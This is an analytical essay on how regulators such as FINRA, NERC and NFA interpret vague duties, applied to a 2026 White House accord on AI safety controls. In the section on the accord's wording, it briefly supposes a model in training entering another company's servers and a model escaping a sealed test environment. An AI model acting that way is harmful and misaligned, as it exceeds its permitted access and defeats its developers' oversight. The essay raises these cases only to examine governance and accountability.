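# Self-Regulatory Organizations Under Public Oversight as a Model for Interpreting AI Commitments

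## Supervised self-regulation and the unclear words in AI safety commitments

A self-regulatory organization (SRO) is a private body that writes and enforces binding rules for its industry under a government agency's supervision. In the United States, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) regulates securities dealers under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) sets and enforces rules for the power grid under the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC). Much of the work at both bodies is interpreting existing rules. For instance, securities dealers must charge customers fair prices, and someone has to decide whether a particular markup is fair.

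AI companies have begun to make promises that raise the same difficulty. A frontier developer, a company that builds the most capable general-purpose AI models, may publish a safety framework that states which risks it tests for and which safeguards it will apply. Several developers may also sign a joint pledge. Outsiders can check these promises only if someone can say what the words mean. If a developer promises "adequate" safeguards and then releases a model, two careful reviewers with the same evidence can agree about the model but disagree about whether the developer kept its word. More testing won't settle this, because they disagree about what "adequate" means.

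### The Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed a pledge of this kind at the White House. Dario Amodei signed for Anthropic, Sundar Pichai for Google, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Jensen Huang for Nvidia and Elon Musk for xAI, which is now part of SpaceX, as Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. According to the detailed account in Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026), each company agreed to put four layers of controls and audits in place:

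1. "Robust internal controls" that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and that keep models from hacking or entering technical systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team with the power to make sure that the controls, monitoring and detection operate as intended, and that the company fixes any problems.
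3. An independent external auditor or evaluator, who assesses from outside whether the same controls operate as intended.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors, which receives reports from the internal teams and the outside auditors and sees that the company deals with what they find.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to work out new safety standards and best practices as models improve. They accepted that it may make sense to write the four steps into law over time, but for now the steps are voluntary. Trump called them "morally binding", and the White House announced no way to enforce them, as Duball noted in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.

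The September text had no dates, but the White House supplied some on 3 December, after its AI task force met the six companies. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form the internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a roadmap for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and each "will aim" to have its board committee meet to review compliance. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, as Stan (2026) pointed out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. The order of the dates is also a little odd, because a company can hire its auditor a month before it has any standards for the auditor to apply.

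### What the wording leaves open

The first unclear word is "robust." Suppose a model in training gets into another company's servers, the developer's monitoring flags the intrusion nine hours later, and engineers stop the run. The text allows one reader to call those controls robust because they caught the problem and ended it, and another to say they failed because their stated purpose is to keep models out of other people's systems.

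The internal team and the outside auditor must both determine whether the controls operate "as intended," and the company decides what is intended. A weak control would therefore pass if it did exactly what its designers wanted. Auditors of financial controls test separately whether a control is well designed and whether people operate it as designed. The accord plainly covers the second test. Whether it also covers the first depends on how "robust" is interpreted, which is the problem discussed above.

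In September the companies promised to partner with an "auditor or evaluator", but the December deadline refers only to an auditor. An accounting firm might check a company's records against its written procedures, while an evaluator would run the model and look for dangerous behavior. The auditor's task has also changed. In September it was to assess whether controls work, but in December it is "to monitor model safety", according to the Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. A company that hires an accounting firm to review its paperwork would have a decent claim to have met the September wording, but a weaker claim to have met December's. The word "independent" is also unclear, because each company will choose and pay its own auditor, and the accord doesn't list the fees, investments and side business that would disqualify one,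 as federal securities rules do in detail for financial auditors.

Even the clause on hacking changed between September and December, from models that enter systems in *unintended* ways (Duball's quotation has "intended ways", presumably a slip) to models that do so in "unexpected" ways. If a developer's tests show that its model sometimes breaks out of a sealed test environment, the developer now expects that behavior but never intended it, so it is unclear whether the December wording still covers it. Quite possibly nobody meant to change what the clause covers, but someone would have to be able to confirm that.

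Some critics objected to the accord's broad language as soon as it appeared, as Rugaber and colleagues reported. Alex Pascal of the Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society argued that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers would reduce the risks. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, was more favorable and saw a path toward a self-regulation standard, with several questions unanswered. Broad wording is defensible. Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, told the Associated Press that the accord balances regulation against the latitude that innovation needs. A precise rule about how to monitor a model would probably be out of date within months, whereas "robust" can stay in the text while its meaning changes with the technology, but only if someone is responsible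 for updating that meaning.

### Who could settle a dispute

Neither the accord, in its published accounts, nor the December statement names anyone to do it. Several people and groups come close.

The board committee comes closest to being an interpreter of the commitments, since the December statement has it reviewing the company's compliance, and to do that it must decide what compliance is. But six companies would have six committees, with no mechanism to reconcile their answers, and each committee would be judging the company that its own members direct. The companies' regular meetings could produce a common reading. Trump seems to have had something like this in mind when he said that they were "really going to be policing each other", as reported in *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026). However, nothing in the published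 terms lets the meeting bind a company that disagrees, and its declared purpose is to write new standards, not to interpret the present ones.

In September, Trump spoke of naming about ten people to "watch over the whole enterprise" and of choosing someone to oversee the agreement. The task force has since formed as the Super Intelligence Force, named after the administration's preferred term for AI and chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reports that it adopted a charter in October. A charter could give the task force the power to interpret the accord. In December, officials announced dates they had agreed with the companies, but no procedure by which a company, an auditor or a member of the public could ask what a term means and get an answer that applies to all six companies.

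Trump told reporters that he was leaving so much to the companies because their models are so complex that "it's very hard to have somebody to come out and get into these models." People have long defended self-regulation in other industries on the similar ground that most of those who understand an industry's work are inside it. Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, gave the usual reply that the public then depends on the companies' intentions. An SRO is meant to use the companies' knowledge without relying only on their intentions.

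### What makes a body an SRO

A company cannot escape an SRO, in the sense used here, by declining to join or by resigning, because the law either makes membership compulsory or gives the SRO jurisdiction over everyone in the business. The SRO's rules are binding, and it can fine those who break them. A government agency, the supervisor, approves or rejects the rules. The industry pays for the SRO through fees or charges, so the money doesn't come out of the supervisor's budget. A company that loses a case before the SRO can appeal to the supervisor, and from there to a federal court. An industry club with a code of conduct does not meet this definition.

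The Joint Commitment has none of these features except, loosely, industry funding. *Governing AI Without Agencies*, a law article published through George Washington University Law School, describes arrangements ranging from voluntary codes to organizations with enforceable rulebooks, audits and sanctions. The article treats antitrust law as the main limit on such private governance, since competitors who agree on how to behave can look like a cartel. An active supervisor eases that problem. In 1975, for example, the Supreme Court held that stock exchange members could not face antitrust liability for fixing commission rates that the SEC had the power to review.

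FINRA has its origins in the Maloney Act of 1938, which allowed associations of securities dealers to register with the SEC and regulate their own members. The National Association of Securities Dealers registered the following year. Membership was voluntary at first, but the Act let members deny nonmembers the trade discounts they gave one another, which made staying out expensive. In 1983 Congress required nearly all dealers who do business with the public to join. Congress had already strengthened the SEC's oversight in 1975 by requiring it to approve most changes to an SRO's rules in advance and letting it add to, delete or amend those rules itself. FINRA took its present form in 2007, when the association merged with the part of the New York Stock Exchange that regulated member firms. Most of its income comes from members' fees. Brokers disciplined by FINRA can appeal within FINRA, then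 to the SEC, then to a federal court of appeals.

Electric utilities founded NERC in 1968, three years after a blackout across the northeastern United States and Ontario, and for almost four decades they followed its standards voluntarily. On 14 August 2003, a much larger blackout cut off power to about 50 million people. A joint US and Canadian task force found that grid operators had violated several of NERC's policies, and its first recommendation was to make the standards mandatory, with penalties. Congress did so in 2005 by adding section 215 to the Federal Power Act. FERC certified NERC under that section in 2006, and the first binding standards took effect in 2007. NERC's jurisdiction covers every user, owner and operator of the high-voltage grid, whether or not it is a member of NERC. Charges based on electricity use fund NERC, and FERC approves its budget. FERC can approve a proposed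 standard or send it back, and it can order NERC to address a subject, but unlike the SEC it cannot rewrite the text. It must also give "due weight" to NERC's technical expertise. A company that NERC fines can appeal to FERC and then to court.

The six AI companies are now roughly where the utilities were before 2003, with voluntary standards and an acknowledgment that law may follow. The comparison is imperfect because NERC had more than thirty years of written operating policies to turn into rules by the time Congress acted, while the accord has four steps and a promise of minimum standards in January.

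### Rules, interpretations, guidance and exemptions

An SRO can clarify a duty in several ways, and much of the conflict around SROs comes from mistaking one for another. The example of a public swimming pool shows the differences.

The pool has a *rule*: "Children must be accompanied by an adult." A parent asks whether sitting in the café counts. The pool's board issues an *interpretation* that "accompanied" means in the water or at the edge of the same pool. The interpretation binds everyone, as the rule does, but it is supposed to clarify the existing duty, not add a new one. The staff also post *informal guidance*, a notice saying that they will normally accept one adult for two children. This guidance is useful and quick to issue, but the board never voted on it. When a school team arrives with one coach and twelve swimmers, the board grants an *exemption*, which lets the team in without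 changing what "accompanied" means.

Now suppose the board announces that "accompanied" means accompanied by an adult with a lifesaving certificate. The board may call this an interpretation, and it may be an excellent idea, but no parent could have inferred this requirement from the original words. The board has made a new rule without following whatever steps a new rule requires.

For an SRO, those steps are the public's main protection, since they typically include notice, a chance to comment and the supervisor's approval. SROs are strongly tempted to skip them because guidance can go out in days. The SEC therefore makes SROs file many of their interpretations as if they were rule changes, and NERC has a formal request for interpretation that ends with a decision by FERC. Most of these requirements don't apply to informal guidance, but companies still have reason to follow it, because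 the staff who write a notice often work alongside the staff who inspect the company.

The same distinctions would matter for the Joint Commitment. Suppose a company's January standards include a promise to review every alert from its monitoring systems within an hour. If that is an interpretation of "robust", any company that takes a day is breaking the September accord. If it is a new promise, it binds only the company that made it, which can presumably drop it later. At present each company may choose whichever reading suits it.

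Whether an SRO could do better depends on four qualities that are hard to combine. The interpreter has to be expert enough to understand the system in dispute and quick enough to answer while the answer still matters. It has to be consistent, so that two companies with the same problem get the same reply. It also has to be accountable to the public, though the industry pays for it and supplies much of its knowledge. An SRO can answer most quickly through informal guidance, but the supervisor sees less of that than of anything else the SRO does. A supervisor that examines every answer causes delays, and may know less about the subject than the people it is checking. FINRA, NERC and a similar body for the futures markets have worked under these pressures for decades, and their disputes are a fair test of whether one body can have all four qualities.

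## Two vague duties made specific: "fair" securities prices and "diligent" supervision in futures

FINRA's predecessor, the National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD), started with a rule requiring fair prices but did not define a fair price. This mattered most when a dealer sold a customer a security from its own holdings instead of acting as an agent for a stated commission. In such a sale, the dealer earns a mark-up, which is the difference between the market price and what the customer pays. In the 1940s, customers often had no way to see the mark-up.

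Once NASD began to punish members for unfair prices, other members wanted to know what a fair mark-up was. They were usually told that it depended on the circumstances, according to a review NASD (1949) prepared for its board of its first ten years. One early chairman told a member that a profit was unfair if disclosing it to three responsible dealers "would shock their conscience." Most dealers could probably have used that test to recognize an outrageous profit, but it was little help in deciding whether 6 percent was too much.

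In 1942 the SEC also proposed a rule requiring dealers to disclose either the mark-up or the market price in these sales. The industry thought this would be "disastrous," and NASD's board used figures from its own inspections to persuade the SEC that the rule was unnecessary. The same discussions led to agreement that dealers needed some guide to reasonable profits. The policy that followed was therefore, at least in part, a substitute for disclosure to customers.

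### The 5 percent policy and the 1944 decision

NASD already had ways to find out what its members charged. Its 1942 questionnaires asked for a run of consecutive trades, on the theory that a long enough run would include any unfair ones. In 1943 it surveyed the membership about mark-ups. Lloyd Derrickson, NASD's general counsel, later summarized the results in a draft revision of the policy that he sent to SEC staff, *Interpretation and Policy with Respect to Markups and Markdowns* (1967). He reported that mark-ups were 3 percent or less on 47 percent of trades and 5 percent or less on 71 percent. NASD's ten-year review said "the overwhelming majority" were below 5 percent, which overstates the share if 29 percent were above it.

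The board then sent members a letter with a policy, effective 31 October 1943, that made "fair" specific. A fair price is one reasonably related to the current market price. The dealer's mark-up is calculated as a percentage of the market price, and 5 percent is a guide to how large it should normally be. The link to the market price matters at least as much as the percentage, though the percentage got most of the attention. Because of this link, a dealer who charges $30 for a $20 stock cannot defend the price by arguing that the stock is really worth $35.

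The board did not make 5 percent a limit, or a level below which a dealer was safe. The board wrote, in wording that appears in a federal appeals court decision, the Tenth Circuit's *Handley Investment Company, Petitioner, v. Securities and Exchange Commission, Respondent* (1965), that a somewhat higher percentage might sometimes be justified for low-priced securities, such as those under $10, but that "5 percent or even a lower rate is by no means always justified."

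Some dealers objected that the 5 percent policy was a new rule, which NASD could not adopt without a vote of its members. The objection had force because a year earlier, in June 1942, the board had asked members to vote on a minimum capital requirement, which they approved by 1,197 to 738. The SEC rejected that requirement after a public hearing, partly because it made a firm's size a condition of membership. The board issued the 5 percent policy as a letter, even though the policy cast doubt on more than a quarter of the trades in NASD's own survey.

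The argument for the board was that members already had a duty to charge fair prices, which they had accepted when they joined. According to Derrickson, the policy restated that duty and required members to consider every relevant circumstance, of which the percentage was only one. In 1944 the SEC held that the policy was an interpretation, so the board had not needed a vote. Derrickson took the decision as support for the board's opinion that no single definition of a fair price could sensibly cover every transaction.

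The decision is easiest to defend on that ground. If 5 percent had been a limit, a dealer who charged 6 percent on 31 October would have broken a rule that did not exist on 30 October. Under a guide, a disciplinary committee still had to examine the trade and decide whether the price was fair, as it had before. But members treat a number from their regulator as more than information, which weakens this defense. Dealers charging 6 percent now expected to have to explain themselves, while those charging 4 percent mostly didn't. By the 1990s a federal appeals court could summarize the policy as a requirement that mark-ups, in general, not exceed 5 percent, which is much closer to a limit than the board had promised.

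### Calculating a mark-up

The policy survives in FINRA's *2121. Fair Prices and Commissions*, as supplementary material attached to the rule. The formula is simple:

mark-up (%) = (price to customer − prevailing market price) ÷ prevailing market price × 100

The prevailing market price is roughly what dealers are paying one another at the time. If there is no better evidence, the best indication of it is what the dealer itself paid, provided that it bought at about the same time. Suppose a stock trades at $20 between dealers. The mark-up depends on that $20 and on the customer's price, and it ignores any gain or loss the dealer made while holding the stock:

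| When the dealer bought | Dealer paid | Market price at the sale | Customer pays | Mark-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes before the sale | $20.00 | $20.00 | $20.80 | 4% |
| Months earlier, before a rise | $16.00 | $20.00 | $20.80 | 4% |
| Months earlier, before a fall | $25.00 | $20.00 | $25.00 | 25% |

In the last row the dealer only breaks even, but the customer has overpaid by $5, which spares the dealer a loss on a bad investment.

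A dealer might try to stay under 5 percent by splitting its profit between two trades. For instance, a customer sells the dealer one stock worth $10,700 for $10,400 and immediately spends the $10,400 on another stock worth $10,000. The dealer has made 2.8 percent on the first trade and 4 percent on the second, both under 5 percent. FINRA's policy is to add the two profits together when the proceeds of one trade pay for the other, so the dealer's mark-up is $700 on a $10,000 purchase, or 7 percent.

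Even then, 7 percent is only the start of the inquiry. FINRA lists seven factors that its committees should weigh:

- **Type of security.** Stocks customarily carry higher mark-ups than bonds.
- **Availability.** A dealer may have to work harder to find a buyer or seller for an inactive security.
- **Price.** Percentages tend to rise as the price of the security falls.
- **Size of the trade.** Handling costs take up a larger share of a small order, so an 8 percent mark-up on a $100 purchase might be fair.
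- **Disclosure.** Telling the customer about the mark-up beforehand counts in the dealer's favor, but it cannot make an excessive mark-up fair.
- **Pattern.** Each trade has to be fair, but FINRA pays particular attention to what a dealer charges over many trades.
- **The dealer's business.** The cost of continuing services that customers need can support a higher mark-up, unless the cost is itself excessive.

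The factors can also count against a dealer who charges less than 5 percent. A large order for a heavily traded stock involves little work and little risk, so a committee could well find a 4 percent mark-up on it unfair. The list doesn't include how much the customer knows, which was one of the circumstances NASD officials mentioned before 1943.

### How well the number worked

In its 1949 review, NASD reported that a steadily growing share of trades took place at 5 percent or less and that complaints about unfair prices had fallen. Excluding one large early case, 227 of the 323 formal complaints in NASD's first decade dated from 1941 to 1943. NASD called the policy a very important reason for the decline, perhaps the most important.

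The evidence for this is weak. The same review acknowledged that NASD lost members during the war and that both NASD and the SEC were short of staff to look for violations. Complaints under NASD's other rules fell along with the complaints about prices, and a guide to mark-ups can't have done much to improve dealers' bookkeeping. The problem also persisted. The SEC (1945) reported that in the year to June 1945 its staff inspected brokers and dealers 825 times and found 137 cases in which prices might not have been reasonably related to the market. That is about one case for every six inspections, and more cases than for any other problem the SEC listed.

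The 5 percent figure was least useful for securities that had no competitive market because one dealer did most of the trading. Customers most needed protection with these securities, and Derrickson wrote that excessive profits most often involved them. The figure mainly reflected the cost of retailing, while such a dealer also takes the risk of holding stock it may not be able to sell. Derrickson's draft proposed comparing these dealers' mark-ups with the normal gap between buying and selling prices in competitive markets, with separate averages for stocks in different price ranges. The draft left these averages blank.

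Oil royalties, which are rights to a share of the income from a well, were another awkward case. NASD's survey had not covered them, NASD never surveyed the few members who sold them, and they had no established market price. The SEC treated what the dealer had recently paid for a royalty as its market price. This gave the formula a base, but it could not show that 5 percent was sensible for a product outside the survey.

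NASD had to clarify its interpretation of the fair-price rule for bonds. Many bonds trade rarely, so two people can agree on the customer's price but disagree about the market price. On 17 September 2003 NASD filed what the SEC (2005) described as a "second interpretation" of the rule, to establish where a dealer should look for the market price. The SEC treated the filing as a proposed rule change and approved it on 16 April 2007 (SEC, *Order Granting Approval to Proposed Rule Change Relating to Additional Mark-Up Policy*, 2007). The change took effect that July, nearly four years after NASD filed it.

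Under this interpretation, the dealer's own recent cost is presumed to be the market price. Suppose a dealer buys a bond at 90, good news about the issuer comes out, other dealers begin trading the bond at 95, and the dealer sells to a customer at 97. The mark-up is 7.8 percent over cost but 2.1 percent over the new market price. The dealer can use the lower figure only if it can show that the news, a change in interest rates or a change in the issuer's credit moved the market. It must then use evidence in a fixed order: trades between dealers in the same bond, trades with institutions, quotations, prices of similar bonds and, as a last resort, economic models. This is much more like a rule than the 1943 letter was, because a dealer can break it by looking at quotations before checking for trades.

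The 5 percent figure has never changed, although NASD and FINRA have reconsidered its status several times. NASD's *Notice To Members 89-20* (1989) proposed to move the policy into the text of the rule and asked members to vote on the changes, 46 years after dealers first demanded a vote. The policy was still a separate interpretation in 2008, when the SEC approved its extension to trades on exchanges, as FINRA's *Regulatory Notice 08-36* (2008) explained. FINRA's *Regulatory Notice 11-08* (2011) proposed to abolish the policy, along with the provision combining profits from linked trades, and to require firms to give retail customers a commission schedule for stocks. FINRA revised the plan in 2013. In 2014 it carried the old text, including the 5 percent policy, into Rule 2121, as Seward & Kissel's *FINRA Proposes New Mark-Up Rule* noted. Many brokers now charge ordinary customers no commission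 on stock trades, so a figure that described normal practice in 1943 is very generous for much of today's market.

### Notice 9070 and diligent supervision

The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) oversees the National Futures Association (NFA), the SRO for the US futures and swaps industry. NFA requires its members to supervise their staff and business diligently. Diligence can't be defined by a number, so NFA periodically issues interpretive notices that describe acceptable supervision in more detail, according to the law firm Chapman and Cutler.

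On 28 August 2015 NFA proposed what became Interpretive Notice 9070, which applied three existing supervision rules to the danger that someone would break into a member's systems or steal customers' data. The notice requires every member to have a written information systems security program (ISSP). *NFA Proposes Adoption of ISSPs (with Lofchie Comment)* reports that NFA first studied what other bodies recommended, including a FINRA report, SEC guidance and a trade association's advice to small firms.

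The National Law Review's *NFA Proposes Interpretive Notice on Information Systems Security Programs* (2015) reported that the program must be "reasonably designed" to protect the firm's systems against threats. The chief executive, the chief technology officer or another executive must approve it in writing. The firm must assess its risks and keep supporting documents, including lists of its critical hardware, software, network connections and databases. It must also choose safeguards, plan its response to a breach and train its employees.

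NFA let each firm decide most of what its program would contain. A program should suit the firm's size, the complexity of its business, its customers and its electronic links to other companies, according to Mondaq's *CFTC Approves NFA Interpretive Notice On Information Systems Security Programs*. A two-person trading adviser and a large futures broker must both have a signed program, but the adviser's might be a few pages long.

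NFA submitted the notice to the CFTC under section 17(j) of the Commodity Exchange Act, which lets an NFA rule take effect ten days after the CFTC receives it, unless NFA asks for approval or the CFTC decides to review it. The CFTC approved Notice 9070. NFA adopted it on 23 October 2015, eight weeks after proposing it, and gave members until 1 March 2016 to comply, according to Dechert's *NFA Adopts Cybersecurity Guidance* (2015). The bond interpretation took more than 40 months from filing to approval. This may be partly because NFA asked for a document whose contents each firm could largely decide, while NASD was trying to settle how to calculate dealers' profits.

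The CFTC approved the requirement to have a program, and NFA's examiners judge whether each program is good enough. NFA reviews programs during routine examinations instead of having firms send them in, and the firm must prove that its program satisfies the notice, as NFA's *Cybersecurity FAQs* explain. This burden of proof matters because the standard is so flexible. Without that burden, an examiner who found a thin program would have to show exactly what was missing.

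Amendments followed in January 2019 and took effect on 1 April. They clarified, in response to members' questions, who could approve a program, and they required training every year, or more often if circumstances required. Under the amendments, most members must also report a security incident in their futures or swaps business to NFA if customers lose money, if the firm loses its own capital, or if state or federal law requires the firm to notify its customers. Dechert (2019) quoted NFA as saying the changes would "provide clarification" on training and approval and "impose a narrowly drawn notification requirement."

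### Whether the notice clarified a duty or created one

NFA's choice of verbs is accurate. Failing to tell NFA about a theft doesn't make a firm's supervision of its staff any less diligent. The duty to report was new, but NFA still put it into an interpretive notice.

The original notice is a closer case. By 2015 it was reasonable to think that a firm holding customers' money and data could not supervise its business diligently while ignoring hackers. Applying an old duty to a new danger like this is what interpretation is for. The requirement for a written and signed program is harder to derive from the word "diligent". On 29 February 2016, a small firm with excellent security but no written program could plausibly claim to be supervising diligently, and the next day it was in violation. By this measure Notice 9070 created more new obligation than the 5 percent policy did, though nobody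 seems to have fought over it in the same way.

One reason may be that less depended on whether the notice was labeled an interpretation. In 1943 that label determined whether dealers got a vote. NFA put its notice through CFTC review even though it called the notice an interpretation, so the CFTC saw the new duties before they bound anyone.

### A percentage compared with a written program

Both texts replace one vague term with another and add something that can be checked. "Fair" became "reasonably related" to the market, plus a percentage, and "diligent" became "reasonably designed", plus a signed document. The percentage and the document are useful for different things.

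With a percentage, the dealer, the examiner and the customer's lawyer can all make the same calculation, and they will usually get the same answer if they agree on the market price. It applies equally to every firm, and an examiner can use it to pick the twenty most unusual trades out of ten thousand. It also measures the outcome for the customer. But NASD could set the figure only because prices are already numbers and it had thousands of trades to survey. A survey of common practice can't show that the practice is fair. If most dealers had been charging 9 percent in 1943, the same method might have produced a 9 percent policy. Publishing a figure can also raise prices, since a dealer who had been charging 2 percent learned from the board's letter that many competitors charged more.

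NFA had no comparable number for security. Counting break-ins at a firm wouldn't work, because a careless firm can go years without one. Requiring a program lets an examiner intervene before anything goes wrong, and the program can suit firms of very different sizes. The requirement is also easier to keep current. NFA revised its notice a little over three years after adopting it, while the securities industry still has its figure from 1943.

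This flexibility means an examiner can easily confirm that a program exists, that an executive signed it and that employees attended the training, without learning whether the safeguards would stop a competent attacker. Two firms with the same risks can adopt different protections and both pass. The six AI companies' January standards will have the same weakness unless someone outside the companies can reject a poor standard. At NFA the examiner has that role, so how well the notice works depends largely on how well the examiner understands computer security.

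## Interpretations filed with the SEC, and two that courts refused to enforce

The CFTC saw NFA's security notice before the notice bound anyone, but FINRA issues many explanations of its rules that the SEC never votes on. FINRA has to file an interpretation with the SEC only if it adds something to the existing rules, and FINRA itself first judges whether it does. In 1994 and 2011, federal appeals courts decided that NASD, FINRA's predecessor, had judged wrongly.

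### How FINRA explains its rules

A regulatory notice goes to every member. Some notices announce new rules, while others explain how existing rules apply to a new product or practice. FINRA also posts questions and answers, often after a new rule takes effect and firms find what it left unclear. On its website, FINRA (2026) lists notices, guidance, frequently asked questions and interpretive questions under the heading "Interpreting the Rules."

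To get an interpretive letter, a firm describes what it plans to do, and lawyers in FINRA's general counsel's office reply with their view of whether a rule permits it. The letter covers only the facts in the firm's question and gives the staff's opinion, not that of FINRA's board. FINRA publishes these letters, so other firms read them, but a firm with slightly different facts has to guess whether the answer would change.

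Supplementary material has more force because it is part of the rulebook. FINRA prints it in numbered paragraphs beneath a rule and files it with the SEC along with that rule. The 5 percent policy is now supplementary material.

Suppose FINRA thinks firms should test their email-screening software once a year. If it says so in a notice, that is advice, although a firm that ignores it may have to explain itself to its examiner. The same sentence in supplementary material could be a duty, and FINRA could fine a firm that skipped the test.

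### Which interpretations FINRA must file

Under section 19(b) of the Securities Exchange Act of 1934, an SRO must file every proposed rule change with the SEC. Congress let the SEC decide when an interpretation counts as a rule change, and the SEC did so in Rule 19b-4.

FINRA applies Rule 19b-4 in two steps. It first asks whether it is making a "stated policy, practice, or interpretation." The SEC (2014) defined that phrase to include any statement available to the members generally, or to a group of them, that sets or changes a "standard, limit, or guideline." The statement can concern members' rights and obligations or the meaning, administration or enforcement of an existing rule. Because the definition includes guidelines, an SRO can't avoid it by calling a number a guide instead of a limit, as NASD did in 1943.

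If the definition covers the statement, FINRA next asks whether an existing rule "reasonably and fairly" implies it. If so, FINRA can publish the statement without filing anything. If not, the statement is a rule change, even if FINRA calls it something else. Matters that concern only FINRA's own administration, such as its office procedures, are an exception.

A letter to one firm isn't generally available, so it would seem to fall outside the definition. But under Rule 19b-4, if an SRO's board approves or ratifies an interpretation that no rule fairly implies, the SRO must file it even if it never publishes it. A private staff letter is still outside the rule, at least until FINRA posts it publicly.

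FINRA's supervision rule, Rule 3110, already requires firms to review their correspondence. FINRA could tell members that emails a chatbot writes to their customers count as correspondence. It wouldn't need to file that interpretation with the SEC, because a careful firm would have reached the same answer by itself. But FINRA would have to file if it told firms that a person must read at least 10 percent of the chatbot's emails each month, because nobody could get that figure from the words of the rule.

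### From filing to approval

A filing contains the proposed text and a short statement of its basis and purpose. The SRO must post it online within two business days. The SEC normally has seven business days to reject a filing that doesn't follow the required form, or 21 calendar days if the proposal is unusually long and also complex or novel. The SEC then publishes a notice and invites comments.

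The SEC's time limits run from the date of that notice. They appear in the U.S. Code's *Registration, responsibilities, and oversight of self-regulatory organizations*, and the last column here applies them to a proposal published on 1 March:

| Days after publication | What the SEC must do by then | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 45 | Approve, disapprove or open proceedings on whether to disapprove | 15 April |
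| 90 | The same, if it extended the first deadline | 30 May |
| 180 | Approve or disapprove, if it opened proceedings | 28 August |
| 240 | The same, if it extended the proceedings | 27 October |

If the SEC misses its deadline, the law treats the change as approved. The SEC must wait at least 30 days before approving a change, unless it publishes a good reason for moving faster.

The SEC must approve a change if it finds the change consistent with the Exchange Act and the SEC's rules under it, and must otherwise disapprove it. It is not supposed to reject an interpretation just because it would have preferred a different one, which leaves FINRA some room to use its own expertise.

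Because the deadlines run from publication, the SEC could once gain time by publishing late. Congress addressed this in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, and the SEC's *Rules of Practice* (2011) put the new procedures into effect. If an SRO publishes its proposal online, the SEC now has 15 days to send the notice to the Federal Register. If it doesn't, the deadlines run from the date of online publication. The bond mark-up interpretation, which took more than 40 months, predates these limits.

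Even then, the SEC approved some interpretations much faster. In May 1994 NASD filed a change to its interpretation on short sales, in which a dealer sells borrowed shares. The change required firms to record, for each sale, how they knew that they could get the shares. The SEC approved it that September, and it was due to take effect on 30 November, according to the chronology in NASD (1995). By January NASD had proposed letting firms rely on standing lists of available shares for a while longer, evidently because the approved version didn't fit the way they worked.

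Much of the delay can also come before the filing. NASD sent members a draft in August 1994 and another in April 1995 to clarify how the duty to recommend suitable investments applied to institutions, such as pension funds. It filed the proposal on 18 September 1995, according to the SEC's *Self-Regulatory Organizations; Notice of Filing of Proposed Rule Change* (1995). The SEC received nine comment letters, and NASD amended the proposal in response to some of them (SEC, 1996). Members still had no final text more than a year and a half after the first draft.

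An SRO can avoid the wait by designating a change as an interpretation of an existing rule. The change then takes effect as soon as the SEC receives it. The SEC can suspend the change within 60 days of the filing, but it must then open proceedings to approve or disapprove the change. A suspension doesn't affect the period when the change was in force, and nobody can challenge the suspension in court. SROs can use the same route for fees, internal administration and certain changes that don't significantly affect investors or competition, though changes in this last group normally have to wait 30 days before they operate. In 2008 the SEC tried to streamline filings further with its *Commission Guidance and Amendment to the Rules Relating to Organization*.

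The SEC may therefore see an interpretation before it takes effect, on the day it takes effect, or not at all. FINRA determines which, at least initially, by how it classifies the interpretation.

### The SEC's power to act by itself

The SEC can amend FINRA's rules under section 19(c) without a proposal from FINRA. It must publish the text and its reasons, accept written comments, let people present their views orally, and explain its decision, including any disputed facts it relied on. The new text becomes part of FINRA's rules, not the SEC's, so FINRA has to enforce wording it may have opposed.

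The SEC can also review any final penalty that FINRA imposes, even if the member doesn't appeal, and can cancel or reduce one that it finds excessive. It can relieve FINRA of responsibility for enforcing a particular provision. If FINRA breaks the law or fails to enforce its rules without a good reason, the SEC can censure it, limit its activities, suspend its registration for up to a year or revoke it.

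These powers probably influence informal guidance too, because FINRA's staff have little reason to publish a reading that they expect the SEC to reject in the next disciplinary appeal. The Cato Institute describes how this influence grew after William O. Douglas, an early SEC chairman, who wanted the exchanges to lead while the government kept "the shotgun, so to speak, behind the door." After Congress expanded the SEC's authority in 1975, the SEC reviewed more rules and penalties and also used informal pressure. The Cato Institute argues that such supervision brings back the delays that self-regulation was meant to avoid. This criticism of the approval process is fair, but it applies less to notices and letters, which FINRA can still issue without an SEC vote.

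### The generative AI notice

On 27 June 2024 FINRA issued Regulatory Notice 24-09, *Artificial Intelligence and Large Language Models*, its most recent notice on members' use of generative AI. FINRA classified it as guidance and linked it to Rule 3110 on supervision and Rule 2210 on communications with the public. The notice's main point is that the existing rules apply to generative AI as they do to any other technology.

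FINRA's notice on generative AI includes an unusually complete disclaimer. Mayer Brown's *FINRA Reminds Members of Regulatory Obligations When Using Generative Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2024) explained to clients that the notice creates no new requirements, offers no new interpretations of existing ones, and doesn't release firms from any obligation. FINRA's web page about AI has a similar disclaimer.

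Under Rule 19b-4, FINRA would have had to file the notice with the SEC if it had set a new standard for what "supervision" means when a firm uses AI. By disclaiming any new interpretation, FINRA took the position that it had nothing to file.

The notice still lists what a firm should address if it uses generative AI in its supervision, for instance to review employees' emails: the reliability of the model, the privacy and integrity of its data, the management of model risk and the governance of the technology, according to PYMNTS's *AI Recordkeeping Raises Compliance Questions for Financial Services Firms* (2026). Some of this follows easily from Rule 3110. If a firm replaced its human email reviewers with a model and never checked whether the model missed customer complaints, FINRA could show that this supervision was unreasonable without citing the notice. It would be harder to show that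 Rule 3110 requires a formal program for managing model risk at a firm whose email review works well.

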